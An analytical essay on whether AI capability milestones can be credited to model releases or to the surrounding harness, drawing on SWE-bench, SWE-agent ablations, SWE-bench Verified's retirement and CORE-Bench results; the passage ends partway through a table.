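# Can AI capability milestones be dated to model releases? Coding agents, cybersecurity, and the software around the model

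## What it means to date a capability, and how credit can be divided

A capability milestone is a claim that, at a particular time, AI systems became able to do some kind of work, such as repairing faults in real software or finding security holes in it. People usually date the milestone to a model's release, as in the claim that coding agents began to work in November 2025. But a language model only takes in and produces text. To repair a fault, it has to run inside other software that supplies the task, executes the commands the model writes and determines when the job is over. Developers keep rewriting that software too, so a jump in scores can come from the model, the software around it, or both.

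The *model* is the trained network, a fixed set of numbers (its weights) that a developer releases under a name on a given date. The *harness* is the software around the model, including prompts, tools, history management and stopping rules. Many writers call it a "scaffold". An *agent* is a model running in a harness, taking actions in a loop and receiving their results.

The vocabulary is new. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts open models, began when an employee couldn't get a consistent answer about "harness" and "scaffold" at a research conference. It defines "harness" narrowly as only the loop that calls the model, and broadly as everything except the model. The broad sense works better for dating milestones because it counts every part of an agent as either model or harness. It also agrees with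 Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, where evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model working together.

### One bug through the loop

In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) describe an early and fairly simple harness of the same name, which illustrates how the parts fit together. They test it on SWE-bench, a benchmark of 2,294 tasks drawn from Python projects. Each task gives the agent a reported issue and the project's code, and the agent passes if the project's tests succeed after its changes.

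The harness first assembles a prompt from instructions, documentation for the available commands, sometimes a worked demonstration, and the bug report. The model (GPT-4 Turbo in the main experiments) replies with brief reasoning and one command, such as a search for a file name. The harness runs the command and sends back the result, sometimes withholding some or all of it. If a search produces more than 50 hits, the harness returns none of them and suggests a narrower query. If the model opens a file, the harness shows at most 100 lines at a time.

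In one of the paper's illustrations, the model is editing a 3,093-line file that deals with a class of equations. It writes a command to replace lines 404 to 407, adding a check that all the powers are the same. The harness then runs a syntax checker over the edit. The edit passes, so the harness shows the model the updated lines and the model continues. If the edit had broken the file, the harness would have discarded it, shown the error and prompted the model to try again.

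The model has no memory between calls, so the harness resends the growing history at every step, but the model can only read a limited amount at once (its context window). SWE-agent shortens the history by reducing each observation before the last five to a single line. Codex, OpenAI's coding harness, waits until the conversation passes a limit counted in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, and then replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents what happened (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*).

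A run also needs a stopping rule. In Codex, a turn ends when the model returns a message to the user instead of another tool call. SWE-agent also had a spending cap of $4 per task, at which point the harness stopped the run and submitted whatever edits existed.

The model only chooses the commands. The harness determines what information the model has when choosing and what happens after a bad choice. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) formally defines a harness as three procedures, *h* = (*C*, *U*, *T*). *C* uses the current state of the run to build the text that the model sees. The model responds with an action, and *U* executes it, collects the result and updates the state. *T* determines whether to stop or repeat the cycle.

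### What a harness contains

Production harnesses are much bigger than that. For *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) read the source code of 13 open-source coding harnesses, each at a fixed version, and compared how they handle the same jobs.

| Part of the harness | What it settles | Range across the 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Control loop | What can happen after each step | A fixed series of stages with no way back (Agentless) to a search through a tree of possible moves (Moatless Tools) |
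| Tools | Which actions the model can take | None (Aider, where the user picks the files), one shell command (mini-swe-agent), up to 37 (Moatless Tools) |
| Edit format | How the model's text becomes a change in a file | One or two formats in most; 13 in Aider, chosen to suit the model |
| Code search | How relevant code reaches the model | Plain text search to a graph database of the whole project |
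| Isolation | Where commands run | The user's own machine to a sealed container |
| History | What the model still sees late in a long run | Everything, until the run crashes (mini-swe-agent), to summaries that a model writes |
| Routing | Which model handles which step | One model throughout; ten of the 13 can use several |
| Memory | What carries over to the next session | Nothing, or notes and rules that the agent wrote earlier |

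The line between model and harness is less clean than the definitions suggest, because routing allows a harness to contain other models. When Rombaut examined Codex, it used a separate model to rate the risk of tool calls, and others to extract memories from past sessions. If a newer model writes the summaries that an older one reads, the score can't be credited to the older model and ordinary code alone. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem in their experiments by using the same model for every auxiliary call and counting those calls toward the run's budget.

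The edit formats show harness builders fitting their software to particular models. The fitting also runs the other way. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that developers may have trained a model under particular conventions for using tools, so that a harness suits it or doesn't before any reasoning about the task begins. (They work at Tessl, a software vendor, and have some interest in the harness mattering. The point seems right all the same.)

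### From a score to a milestone

A benchmark result is usually a *pass rate*, the share of the benchmark's tasks that an agent completes. It can be written as *S*(*m*, *h*, *b*), where *m* is the model, *h* the harness and *b* the *token budget*, the amount of text the model may read and write on one task before the harness stops it. SWE-agent's result on a 300-task subset of SWE-bench is *S*(GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-agent, $4) = 18%, with the budget in dollars. Gorinova and colleagues add an easily overlooked variable, a setting on some models for how much computation goes into each answer. Changing it can change the score while the model's name stays the same, so *b* should include it.

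Reports tend to drop *h* and *b* and print the score next to the model's name. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) distinguishes three readings of such a number, as a property of the model, of the benchmark (in tracking the field's progress) or of the agent, and argues that only the last is well defined. This goes a little too far. One can define a model's own score as the highest that any harness gets out of it at a given budget:

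*S*\*(*m*, *b*) = max over *h* of *S*(*m*, *h*, *b*)

Looking for that maximum is called *elicitation*, and it involves finding the prompts, tools and settings that bring out a model's best performance. The maximum is a meaningful quantity, but nobody can try every harness. Leaving luck aside, a published score is therefore only a lower bound on *S*\*.

To turn a score into a milestone, someone has to choose a task set, a *threshold*, and how reliably the agent must succeed. The task set matters because 70% on small self-contained bugs and 70% on week-long projects are different achievements. The threshold is the level of performance that counts as reaching the milestone. Reliability matters because the same agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next.

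Anthropic distinguishes pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, from pass^*k*, the chance that all *k* do. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time on each attempt gets at least one success in three about 98% of the time, and three out of three about 42% of the time. An average pass rate doesn't show how consistent an agent is on each task. An agent that always solves the same half of the tasks and one that solves every task half the time both have a pass rate of 50%, but if the milestone requires three successes in a row, the first scores 50% and the second 12.5%. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, includes reliability in its *time horizon* measure, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

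### Three dates

Even with all of that pinned down, "when could AI do this?" has three answers.

The *demonstration date* is the day somebody first ran an agent that crossed the threshold. It depends on which models and harnesses existed by then and on whether anyone had combined and tested them.

The *latent date* is the release date of the earliest model that could have crossed the threshold in some harness, including one that nobody built until later. It can't be later than the release of the model in the demonstration, and estimates of it can only move earlier, because a better harness may show that an older model was good enough. The definition must limit the harness, because one with the answers written into it, or with a newer model doing the hard steps, would let almost any model cross the threshold. A sensible rule admits only harnesses that contain no later model and whose builders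 didn't work from the test tasks.

The *adoption date* is when people began to use the capability in their work. Price, speed, habit and product quality all affect it, and so does reliability, because a user who has to check every result may prefer to do the job by hand. Adoption usually comes later than the demonstration and doesn't necessarily follow any benchmark closely.

People who disagree about a milestone often have different dates in mind. "The model could already do it" is a claim about the latent date, so a record of the first success doesn't refute it.

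### Dividing the credit: an invented example

Suppose a developer has an old and a new model, and an old and a new harness. The task set and the budget stay the same, and the pass rates come out like this:

| | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10% | 20% |
| New model | 30% | 70% |

The model's share of the 60-point gain depends on whether the model or the harness is released first, even though the software is the same in both cases. If the model comes first, the score rises from 10 to 30, then to 70 with the new harness, so the model gets credit for 20 points and the harness for 40. If the harness comes first, the score rises from 10 to 20, then to 70 with the new model, so the harness gets credit for 10 points and the model for 50.

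The usual solution is to average each contribution over the orders, which gives the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing what a group earns together. The model gets (20 + 50) / 2 = 35 points and the harness gets (40 + 10) / 2 = 25, for a total of 60. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) uses the Shapley value to divide the improvement in image recognition among better algorithms, more computing power and more data, because in a nonlinear model simple ratios of coefficients don't give each factor's share. In most of its comparisons, algorithms account for between 25% and 70% of the gain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) does the same for text models, with algorithms and computing power as the two contributors. Averaging still leaves some arbitrary choices. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the measured gain from better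 algorithms depends strongly on the scale of computing and on the reference point for the comparison.

The 60 points can also be divided into three parts. The new model alone adds 20, the new harness alone adds 10, and the remaining 30 appear only when both are present. This remainder is the *interaction*, which arises when a harness's effect depends on the model inside it. The Shapley value splits the interaction equally, so the model gets 20 + 15 = 35 points and the harness gets 10 + 15 = 25.

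That can mislead. *CO-GRAFT* (2026) divides a search agent's work into four roles and measures all 16 combinations of trained and untrained roles to work out what reinforcement learning added in each. With one small model, the trained reasoning role adds 18.8 points alone and has a Shapley value of 20.6, so the Shapley value is a fair summary. With another, the same role adds 0.1 points alone and has a Shapley value of 10.3. Nearly all of that credit comes from combinations with other roles, so someone who saw only the 10.3 would overestimate what the role adds alone.

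The size of the interaction also depends on the scale. In percentage points, it is half the gain (30 of 60). On the log-odds scale, it is about 29% of the gain. Equal steps on that scale multiply the odds of success by the same factor, so moving from 10% to 20% counts for more than moving from 45% to 55%. Neither scale is the true one, so the claim that half the progress needed both depends partly on the choice to measure in percentage points.

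A milestone's date is a worse guide to credit than the points are, because a threshold turns a gradual rise into a yes or no. If the threshold is 50%, neither the new model alone (30%) nor the new harness alone (20%) crosses it, but together they do, so the milestone is dated to whichever came out last. If the harness came out in spring and the model in autumn, the model would be said to have "made agents work", and if the order were reversed, the harness would. The Shapley value, applied to the crossing itself, gives each exactly half the credit, however the points are split.

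If the threshold is lowered to 25%, the new model crosses it on its own but the new harness doesn't, so the date is the model's release regardless of which came out first. At 15%, either change is enough, and the date is that of whichever came out first. The choice of threshold therefore determines which product gets the credit.

The latent date is steadier. With these two harnesses, only the new model reaches the 50% threshold, so the latent date is the new model's release, even if the harness that revealed the capability came half a year later. A third harness that lifted the old model to 50% would move the latent date back to the old model's release.

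In practice, half of the table is often missing. Hugging Face notes that companies design and optimise products such as Claude Code and Codex as a specific harness paired with a specific model. If both change at once, the public record may contain only the 10% and 70% figures, which aren't enough to calculate how much each change contributed.

### Four tests

Filling in the table takes experiments, and there are four that people run or could run.

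**Changing the model in a fixed harness** gives 20 points in the example with the old harness and 50 with the new one. Both figures are correct, but they measure slightly different things. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, reports a real case in which one version of SWE-agent went from 49.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 73.2% with Claude Opus 4. If the budget and the rest of the set-up also stayed the same, the harness can't have caused that rise. The test doesn't show whether the older model would have caught up in a harness that suited it better. *When Agents Fail* (2026) finds that changing the harness can even reverse model rankings within a single benchmark.

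**Changing the harness around a fixed model** gives 10 points with the old model and 40 with the new in the example. Yang and colleagues ran this test on GPT-4 Turbo, which scored 18% with SWE-agent and 11% with a plain Linux shell. A gain of this kind can't come from better weights, but it may come from using more resources. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) asks that such comparisons report what support changed, which outcome it affected and what resources it consumed.

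The test also doesn't identify which part of the harness was responsible for the result. Mullen and Gunderman (2026), in *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, describe developers at this stage who see a composite score move by a few points and don't know why. Switching parts on one at a time may not reveal the cause, because the parts also interact with one another. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) covers all 32 combinations of five harness components and finds that they can interfere with one another, in a pattern that reverses between a model with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion.

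**Run the full grid.** Every model goes into every harness, with *reruns* (the same model in the same harness on the same tasks, with nothing changed) to show how much the scores move by luck. Only this test measures the interaction. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) uses such a crossed design for agents that do scientific work, and remarks that researchers rarely answer the question of model against scaffold directly. Wang and colleagues ran five models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each, which comes to 8,025 runs. They then split the variation in scores into four parts:

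score = overall mean + model effect + harness effect + interaction + run-to-run deviation

Squaring each part and adding up over all runs gives its share of the total variation. In the invented example, with no run-to-run deviation, this formula gives the model 59%, the harness 30% and the interaction 11%, even though half of the 60-point gain needed both changes. The interaction share is small because the formula averages each effect over both settings of the other factor (the averaged gains are 35 and 25 points, the Shapley values again), so much of the gain that needed both changes is counted in the separate shares for the model and the harness. A small interaction share is therefore weak evidence that model and harness contribute independently.

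The shares also describe only the models and harnesses in the grid. The harness's share would be very large in a grid of five nearly equal models, but it might be close to zero in a grid with one model from 2023 and one from 2026. The interaction is also hard to measure precisely because it combines four scores. If their errors are independent and equal in size, its standard error is twice that of a single score.

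**Running old models in new harnesses** is one cell of the grid, the 20% in the example, but it deserves a separate test because it bears directly on the latent date. If an old model crosses the threshold in a later harness, the model had the capability when it was released, and the demonstration date reflects how long the harness took to develop. A failure is weaker evidence, because the newer harness may be suited to how newer models behave or may need a longer context window than the old model has. Yang and colleagues found that Llama 3's 8,000-token context window was too small for their agent, but a harness that cut more from the context might have worked.

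Clean examples are scarce. The closest is probably in the same survey, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranges from 33.6% in SWE-agent to 53.6% in PatchPilot, a harness from the following year. The later harness seems to have gotten 20 more points out of an existing model, but the comparison may mix the two versions that Anthropic released under that name in 2024. Settling this would require running one archived version in both harnesses, at the same budget, on tasks that PatchPilot's builders hadn't used to develop it.

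## SWE-bench: the first coding agents, 2023 to 2026

Developers were running language models in a loop before the models could make much use of it. AutoGPT, an open-source program from the spring of 2023, called GPT-4 repeatedly so that the model could set itself sub-tasks, act on them and read the results. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, cite it as their example of an autonomous agent built on a language model. They also note that techniques for improving a model after training often start to work only once the model is large enough. AutoGPT's reputation for losing track of what it was doing on long tasks is consistent with this, but the evidence is mostly anecdotal.

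A proper test arrived in October 2023, when Jimenez, Yang and colleagues published *SWE-bench*. They collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. They kept the accepted changes that resolved a reported issue and modified the project's tests. They then ran those tests before and after each change and kept only the 2,294 tasks in which at least one test went from failing to passing.

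On average, the issue text is 195 words long, the codebase has 438,000 lines, and the human fix edits about 33 lines in one or two files. The agent never sees the tests, but its edit has to make the failing ones pass without breaking any that passed before.

The first harness gave the model one attempt at writing a patch. A keyword search ranked the project's files by their similarity to the issue, and the harness put as many as would fit into the prompt. Claude 2 did best in the original paper, solving 1.96% of the tasks. The set-up partly explains the low score. When the prompt had room for 27,000 tokens of code, the search missed every file that needed editing in almost half of the tasks, and more than half of Claude 2's patches were too malformed to apply to the code. But when Jimenez and colleagues gave Claude 2 the right files, it still solved only 4.8%, and hiding most of the irrelevant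 code in those files raised that to just 5.9%. So poor search wasn't the main obstacle. These runs don't show what Claude 2 could have done if it had been able to run its code and try again.

### Devin and SWE-agent

In March 2024 the start-up Cognition published *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, whose title claims a milestone. According to Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024), Devin solved 79 of 570 randomly chosen tasks, or 13.86%. It could browse the project, edit files and run tests for up to 45 minutes per task. Of its successful runs, 72% took more than ten minutes, which Cognition interpreted as a sign that being able to iterate helped.

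This was a sevenfold jump from 1.96%, but nobody outside Cognition could say where it came from. Cognition's report doesn't name the underlying models, and The Decoder complained at the time that the company had disclosed little about the models or the architecture. Cognition acknowledged that the earlier scores weren't strictly comparable, since the models behind them couldn't navigate the files.

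SWE-agent, the harness whose loop the previous section followed, came out the same spring and made the comparison possible. Yang and colleagues reported results for two models that also had scores in the old retrieval set-up, on all 2,294 tasks:

| | Retrieval, one attempt | SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.31% | 12.47% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.79% | 10.46% |

The new harness added about 11 points to GPT-4 Turbo's score and 7 to Claude 3 Opus's, which reversed their ranking. The larger gain for GPT-4 Turbo is fairly unsurprising, because Yang and colleagues had developed the interface with that model. Some of the 11 points may also come from a larger budget, since the average solved task cost $1.59 with GPT-4 Turbo in SWE-agent, compared with $0.13 with retrieval.

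With sampling error, Devin's score could be from about 11% to 17%, so it is hard to distinguish from SWE-agent's 12.47%. Yang and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 Turbo from November 2023. If the milestone is 10% on SWE-bench, its latent date is November 2023 at the latest, some months before anyone demonstrated it.

### What the interface changed

GPT-4 Turbo solved 18% of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite, the easier 300-task subset, when it used SWE-agent, and 11% when it used a plain Linux shell. SWE-agent did better because it made each step easier for the model to carry out.

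When looking for code in a shell, the model tends to move from directory to directory or run a search that prints pages of irrelevant lines. To edit a file, it has to rewrite the whole file or use a search-and-replace command, which is clumsy for changing several lines at once. Neither method shows the model the edited file. SWE-agent replaces these methods with the capped search, scrolling viewer and syntax-checked edit command described earlier.

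Yang and colleagues then altered one feature at a time, keeping GPT-4 Turbo fixed:

| Version of SWE-agent | Score on Lite | Tasks solved, of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 18.0% | 54 |
| No edit command | 10.3% | 31 |
| Edit command without the syntax check | 15.0% | 45 |
| Search results shown one by one | 12.0% | 36 |
| No search commands | 15.7% | 47 |
| Viewer shows 30 lines instead of 100 | 14.3% | 43 |
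| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% | 38 |
| Full history kept | 15.0% | 45 |
| No worked demonstration | 16.3% | 49 |

Without the edit command, the agent did no better than it had in the plain shell. It did worse with a search tool that showed matches one by one, as many editors for humans do, than with no search commands at all, because the model would go through every match and use up its budget or its context window.

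The syntax check seems to matter because one failed edit is often followed by more. In the full benchmark run, just over half of the attempts at a task included at least one failed edit. An edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but after a single failure the chance dropped to 57.2%.

Some of the differences in the table are small enough to be luck. For example, the agent solved only five fewer tasks without the demonstration. The losses from separately removing the edit command, the search commands, the limited viewer, the trimmed history and the demonstration sum to 20 points, which is more than the agent's entire score. The features must overlap or depend on one another, so the ablations can't show how many points each one contributed.

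### A pipeline, a cleaner test set and a simpler loop

By the summer of 2024 it wasn't clear that agents were the right approach. *Agentless* (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes a harness in which the model never chooses what to do next. The harness first gives the model the project's file tree and has it pick the files likely to contain the bug, then adds others found by a similarity search. It narrows the choice to classes and functions, then to particular lines. The model writes several candidate patches for those lines, along with tests meant to reproduce the bug. The harness runs these tests and the project's existing ones, and submits the patch that ranks highest.

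This fixed sequence solved 32% of Lite, more than any open-source agent at the time, for $0.70 per issue. Xia and colleagues argued that the models of the day easily went wrong when planning their own steps, and that one bad step could spoil everything after it. The result is good evidence that autonomy wasn't yet worthwhile, at least among open-source systems.

They also read the tasks in Lite by hand. The issue text contained the exact fix in 4.3% of tasks, lacked information needed to solve the task in 10%, and suggested a misleading solution in 5%. For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 tasks from the original benchmark, with three people on each. They flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject a valid solution and 38.3% for vague descriptions. One task required a warning whose exact wording appeared nowhere in the issue. After discarding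 these and other faulty tasks, OpenAI released 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

GPT-4o in the Agentless harness scored 33.2% on the new set, compared with 16% on the original. With the same model and harness, the score doubled because the tasks had changed. Part of the increase came from an easier mix of tasks, but OpenAI found that scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the discarded tasks had been impossible. A chart running from Claude 2's 1.96% on the original set to GPT-4o's 33.2% on the new one therefore overstates how much both models and harnesses improved.

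Another comparison in the same announcement better isolates the effect of the harness. GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite ranged from 2.7% with an early retrieval harness to 28.3% with one called CodeR. OpenAI was using the benchmark to judge whether its models were becoming dangerously autonomous, and it concluded that testing a model once before release wasn't enough, because outsiders could keep improving what it can do after release.

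Two months later, agents were popular again. Anthropic tested its upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a harness with a prompt, a tool for running shell commands and a tool for viewing and editing files. The model worked until it stopped on its own or ran out of its 200,000-token context. It solved 49% of Verified, compared with the previous best of 45%.

"Simple" here means having few parts. The fixed sequence of steps was gone, but Anthropic put a lot of work into the tool descriptions, looking for ways a model might misread them. The edit tool replaced a passage only if it occurred exactly once in the file, and otherwise returned an error. The tools also required full file paths, because models lost track of relative ones after changing directory. These guardrails were much like those that had helped SWE-agent.

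### Two attempts to size the gap

Gains from models and gains from harnesses would be easier to compare in a common unit. Davidson and colleagues had proposed one, the *compute-equivalent gain*, before any of these agents existed. If a model with training compute *C* reaches some score with the help of a technique, and a model without the technique would need training compute *C*′ to match it, the gain is *C*′/*C*.

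Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that had learned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, illustrates this. It beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks, although GPT-3's training took about 20 times as much computing. On those benchmarks, tool use was therefore worth more than a 20-fold increase in training computing. Most of the techniques in the survey were worth more than a 5-fold increase. The one closest to a coding agent, which worked on short programming exercises, was worth more than a 10-fold increase, but running it cost about 80 times as much as getting a single answer from the model.

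Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and they don't put much confidence in any individual estimate. Gains may also vary with model size, an effect they didn't try to quantify. For SWE-agent, the calculation also needs a bigger model that reaches the same score unaided. No model in the retrieval results came anywhere near 12.47%, and developers had mostly stopped publishing how much compute they used in training. The unit is useful for older and smaller models but not for frontier models, where people most want to separate the model's contribution from that of the software around it.

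In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) ran 17 models in the same plain harness, which had a shell, a Python interpreter and a file editor. They stopped each run after 50 messages or 2 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified in this harness, while the best public entry known to use that model scored 62.2%. The researchers call these the "low-elicitation" and "high-elicitation" estimates.

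The 29-point gap between them isn't all due to better software. Pimpale and colleagues explain that the top harnesses usually use more computing on each task and often have knowledge of the benchmark built in, such as separate prompts for isolating a bug and for writing a test, so both *h* and *b* changed. Starace (2026) also points out in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* that the gap is for a single model on a single benchmark.

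The low figure of 33% also looks doubtful, because Anthropic got 49% with a harness that was hardly more elaborate. The cap of 50 messages may explain the difference, since Anthropic mentions successful runs that took hundreds of turns, which the cap would have cut short. The 33% may also belong to the older of the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Either way, "low elicitation" covers a wide range of scores.

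Pimpale and colleagues forecast that plain harnesses would score 54% in January 2026 and the best ones 87%. Plain harnesses reached 54% early, but the top score was still only 80.9% in February 2026. So the gap narrowed, although the forecast had it staying about the same.

### mini-SWE-agent

The mini-SWE-agent harness, released in July 2025, beat the low forecast. It scored 65% on Verified with 100 lines of Python, according to SWE-bench's news page. It gives the model a shell and a simple loop, and omits the special search commands, file viewer and checked edit command, which had added 7 points to GPT-4 Turbo's score.

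SWE-bench's maintainers now use mini-SWE-agent to compare models because it is so simple. Their "bash only" comparison runs every model in it. Their full leaderboard accepts any system, including ones that make several attempts and review them, so a system's rank there is weak evidence of how capable its model is.

It also allows a rough comparison across time. In 2024 GPT-4 Turbo scored 11% in a plain shell, and in 2025 a newer model scored 65% in something very similar. The task sets (Lite and Verified), prompts and budgets differ, but OpenAI had found that scores rose much less in moving from Lite to Verified than from the full benchmark to Verified. Most of the 54-point gain probably came from the models. This is the strongest evidence in the series that models drove the progress. The record scores are weaker evidence because the harness changed nearly every time.

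Using the same harness for every model measures how well each one works with a bare shell, not how well it works in the product people will use. It may also suit some models better than others, because a model trained to use a particular editing tool has to work without it. Gorinova and colleagues cite reports that Claude Opus 4.5 gains 4 to 10 points on Verified from a custom harness, a topic covered in a later section.

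Even a common harness can change. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark itself, significantly upgraded its harness in February 2026, according to its page *SWE-bench Verified*. Scores from before and after the upgrade are comparable only if Epoch also ran the older models with the new harness.

### Why OpenAI dropped the benchmark

In the same month, OpenAI gave up on the benchmark it had helped to create. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out why, engineers audited 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a particular function name that wasn't in the issue, and others checked for features that weren't requested there.

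That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If a model can't solve those legitimately, the highest fair score is around 84%, so the leading agents were already close to that limit. This could also explain why the gap between plain and elaborate harnesses narrowed, since neither had much room left to improve.

The second problem was that models had memorized parts of some tasks. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) about the tasks, and each could reproduce parts of the original fix or the task text for some of them. Gemini 3 Flash could do this when given only a task's identifier. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of these, its reasoning mentioned a parameter that was required by the hidden tests but not by the issue, and roughly which release of the project had introduced it.

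These probes show that the models had seen some of the answers, but not how many points this added to their scores. The exposure still weakens the case for crediting the models with the rise from 11% to 65%. Memorised fixes are stored in the weights, so a test that holds the harness fixed counts them as the model's contribution even though they aren't skill. The early scores look less affected. Jimenez and colleagues found little difference between issues from before and after 2023 for most models, although GPT-4, tested on a quarter of the tasks, solved 1.96% of the older issues and none of the newer ones.

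Passing the benchmark's tests also doesn't guarantee that a patch is correct or good enough to merge. Gorinova and colleagues cite one study in which 7.8% of the passing patches failed tests written by the projects' developers, and another in which maintainers would not have merged many of the passing patches. OpenAI now recommends a different benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder signs of memorisation.

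### Looking for a threshold

Solving half of SWE-bench Verified is the obvious candidate for a milestone. Anthropic's 49% in October 2024 was five tasks short, and the 62.2% entry later passed it easily with a model of the same name. The latent date is no later than October 2024, and it could be as early as June if that entry used the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With slightly better luck, the upgraded model would have reached 50% at its release and gotten all the credit for the milestone. But 50% is an arbitrary threshold, and an agent at that level still failed to fix half of a set of mostly small bugs.

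The kind of harness that scored best gives a better argument for the same release. In the summer of 2024, the leading open-source system was a pipeline that fixed the model's steps in advance. By October, the top score overall belonged to a model that had two tools and chose its own steps, and by the following July a model with only a shell scored 65%. At some point in that year, models became able to sustain the kind of loop that AutoGPT had tried to run in 2023. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the first clear sign of this change in the series, but I'd be wary of a date that rests on a four-point lead in a harness that Anthropic had tuned for that model.

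## CORE-Bench and ARC-AGI-3: scores that rose when only the harness changed

On SWE-bench, models and harnesses usually changed together. The harness's effect is easier to isolate on two other benchmarks. The organisation that runs each one tested a single frontier model in two harnesses, and in each case the scores differed by more than 35 points.

### Reproducing published papers

*CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) has 270 tasks at three levels of difficulty, based on 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine. At the hardest level, CORE-Bench Hard, the agent gets a paper's code and data with a file of instructions. It has to install the software that the code depends on, work out which command to run, and answer questions about the output, such as a neural network's accuracy on test data. It passes a task only if every answer is right.

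To decide which answers count as correct, the researchers ran each paper's code three times and computed a 95% prediction interval, the range in which another run's result should fall. They set aside half of the papers for developing agents. Scores on Hard come from the other 45, so each task is worth about 2.2 percentage points.

The harness affected scores from the start. GPT-4o solved 6.7% of CORE-Bench Hard tasks in a lightly modified AutoGPT and 21.5% in CORE-Agent, a version of AutoGPT that Siegel and colleagues adapted to the benchmark in a few days. They added a check that the agent had submitted its answers in the right format, and hints such as installing all dependencies before running anything. They guessed that stronger models would need less such help.

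CORE-Bench later became part of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a Princeton project. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, report 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000. Foundations and Princeton paid for the work, and OpenAI gave credits for running its models. HAL was a response to the problem that published scores rarely share a harness. For only two of the nine benchmarks had anyone run four or more of the nine models in the same one. HAL therefore built or adopted standard harnesses for each benchmark and swapped the models inside them. (It calls these "scaffolds", and uses "harness" for its own software that runs the tests.)

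The design assumed that models and harnesses were only loosely coupled, so that one harness could serve every model reasonably well.

### How HAL came to call it solved

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, HAL ran the model in CORE-Agent. Opus 4.5 scored 42%, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, then told HAL that Opus 4.5 did far better in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding harness, and that some correct answers were being marked wrong. HAL spent three days checking both claims. On 3 December it published *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

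| Harness for Opus 4.5 | Grading | Tasks passed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent | Original | 19 of 45 | 42.2% |
| Claude Code | Original | 35 of 45 | 77.8% |
| Claude Code | Corrected by hand | 42 of 44 | 95.5% |

The new harness added about 36 points and the corrected grading about 18. A bigger budget can't explain the gain from the harness, because *CORE-Bench Hard*, HAL's leaderboard for the benchmark, lists a cost of $87 for the Claude Code run and at least $153 with CORE-Agent.

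Some of the grading errors came from the prediction intervals. If a paper's code gave exactly the same number three times, the interval had no width, and a tiny rounding difference counted as a failure. Other questions allowed more than one reasonable reading. HAL accepted Opus 4.5's answers on eight tasks and removed a ninth, whose dataset had disappeared from the web. (Eight more passes would make 43, so presumably one of the eight, or the removed task, had already passed.) HAL says nobody had noticed these errors when the best agents scored around 20%, because they show up only once an agent gets far enough to encounter them.

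HAL regraded only the Claude Code run, so the 36/18 split is slightly uncertain. If those eight tasks were the only misgraded ones, Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent would score between 43% and 61% under the corrected grading. The harness would then account for 34 to 52 points of the 53-point rise, which is most of it even at the low end.

The grading matters more for the date. HAL had planned to open a private test set once an agent passed 80%, and 77.8% falls just short. CORE-Agent couldn't have reached 80% even with the most generous regrading, so passing the threshold required both the harness change and the regrading. The demonstration date is 3 December 2025, and the latent date is no later than Opus 4.5's release the month before. The latent date may be earlier, because Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September, passed 28 tasks in Claude Code under the original grading. It would have scored 82%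 if it had also given acceptable answers to all eight disputed tasks.

"Solved" also has a narrow meaning here. The papers come from CodeOcean, a site that hosts runnable research code, and *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) points out that this biases the benchmark toward projects that were already reproducible. HAL also reports that it chose code that runs in under 45 minutes, and that the questions cover only some of each paper's results.

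### Other models gained less

HAL has results for three other Claude models in both harnesses. Its pages for *CORE-Agent* and *Claude Code* give these scores, all with the original grading:

| Model | CORE-Agent | CORE-Agent, high reasoning | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 28.9% | 33.3% | 46.7% |
| Opus 4.1 | 51.1% | 42.2% | 42.2% |
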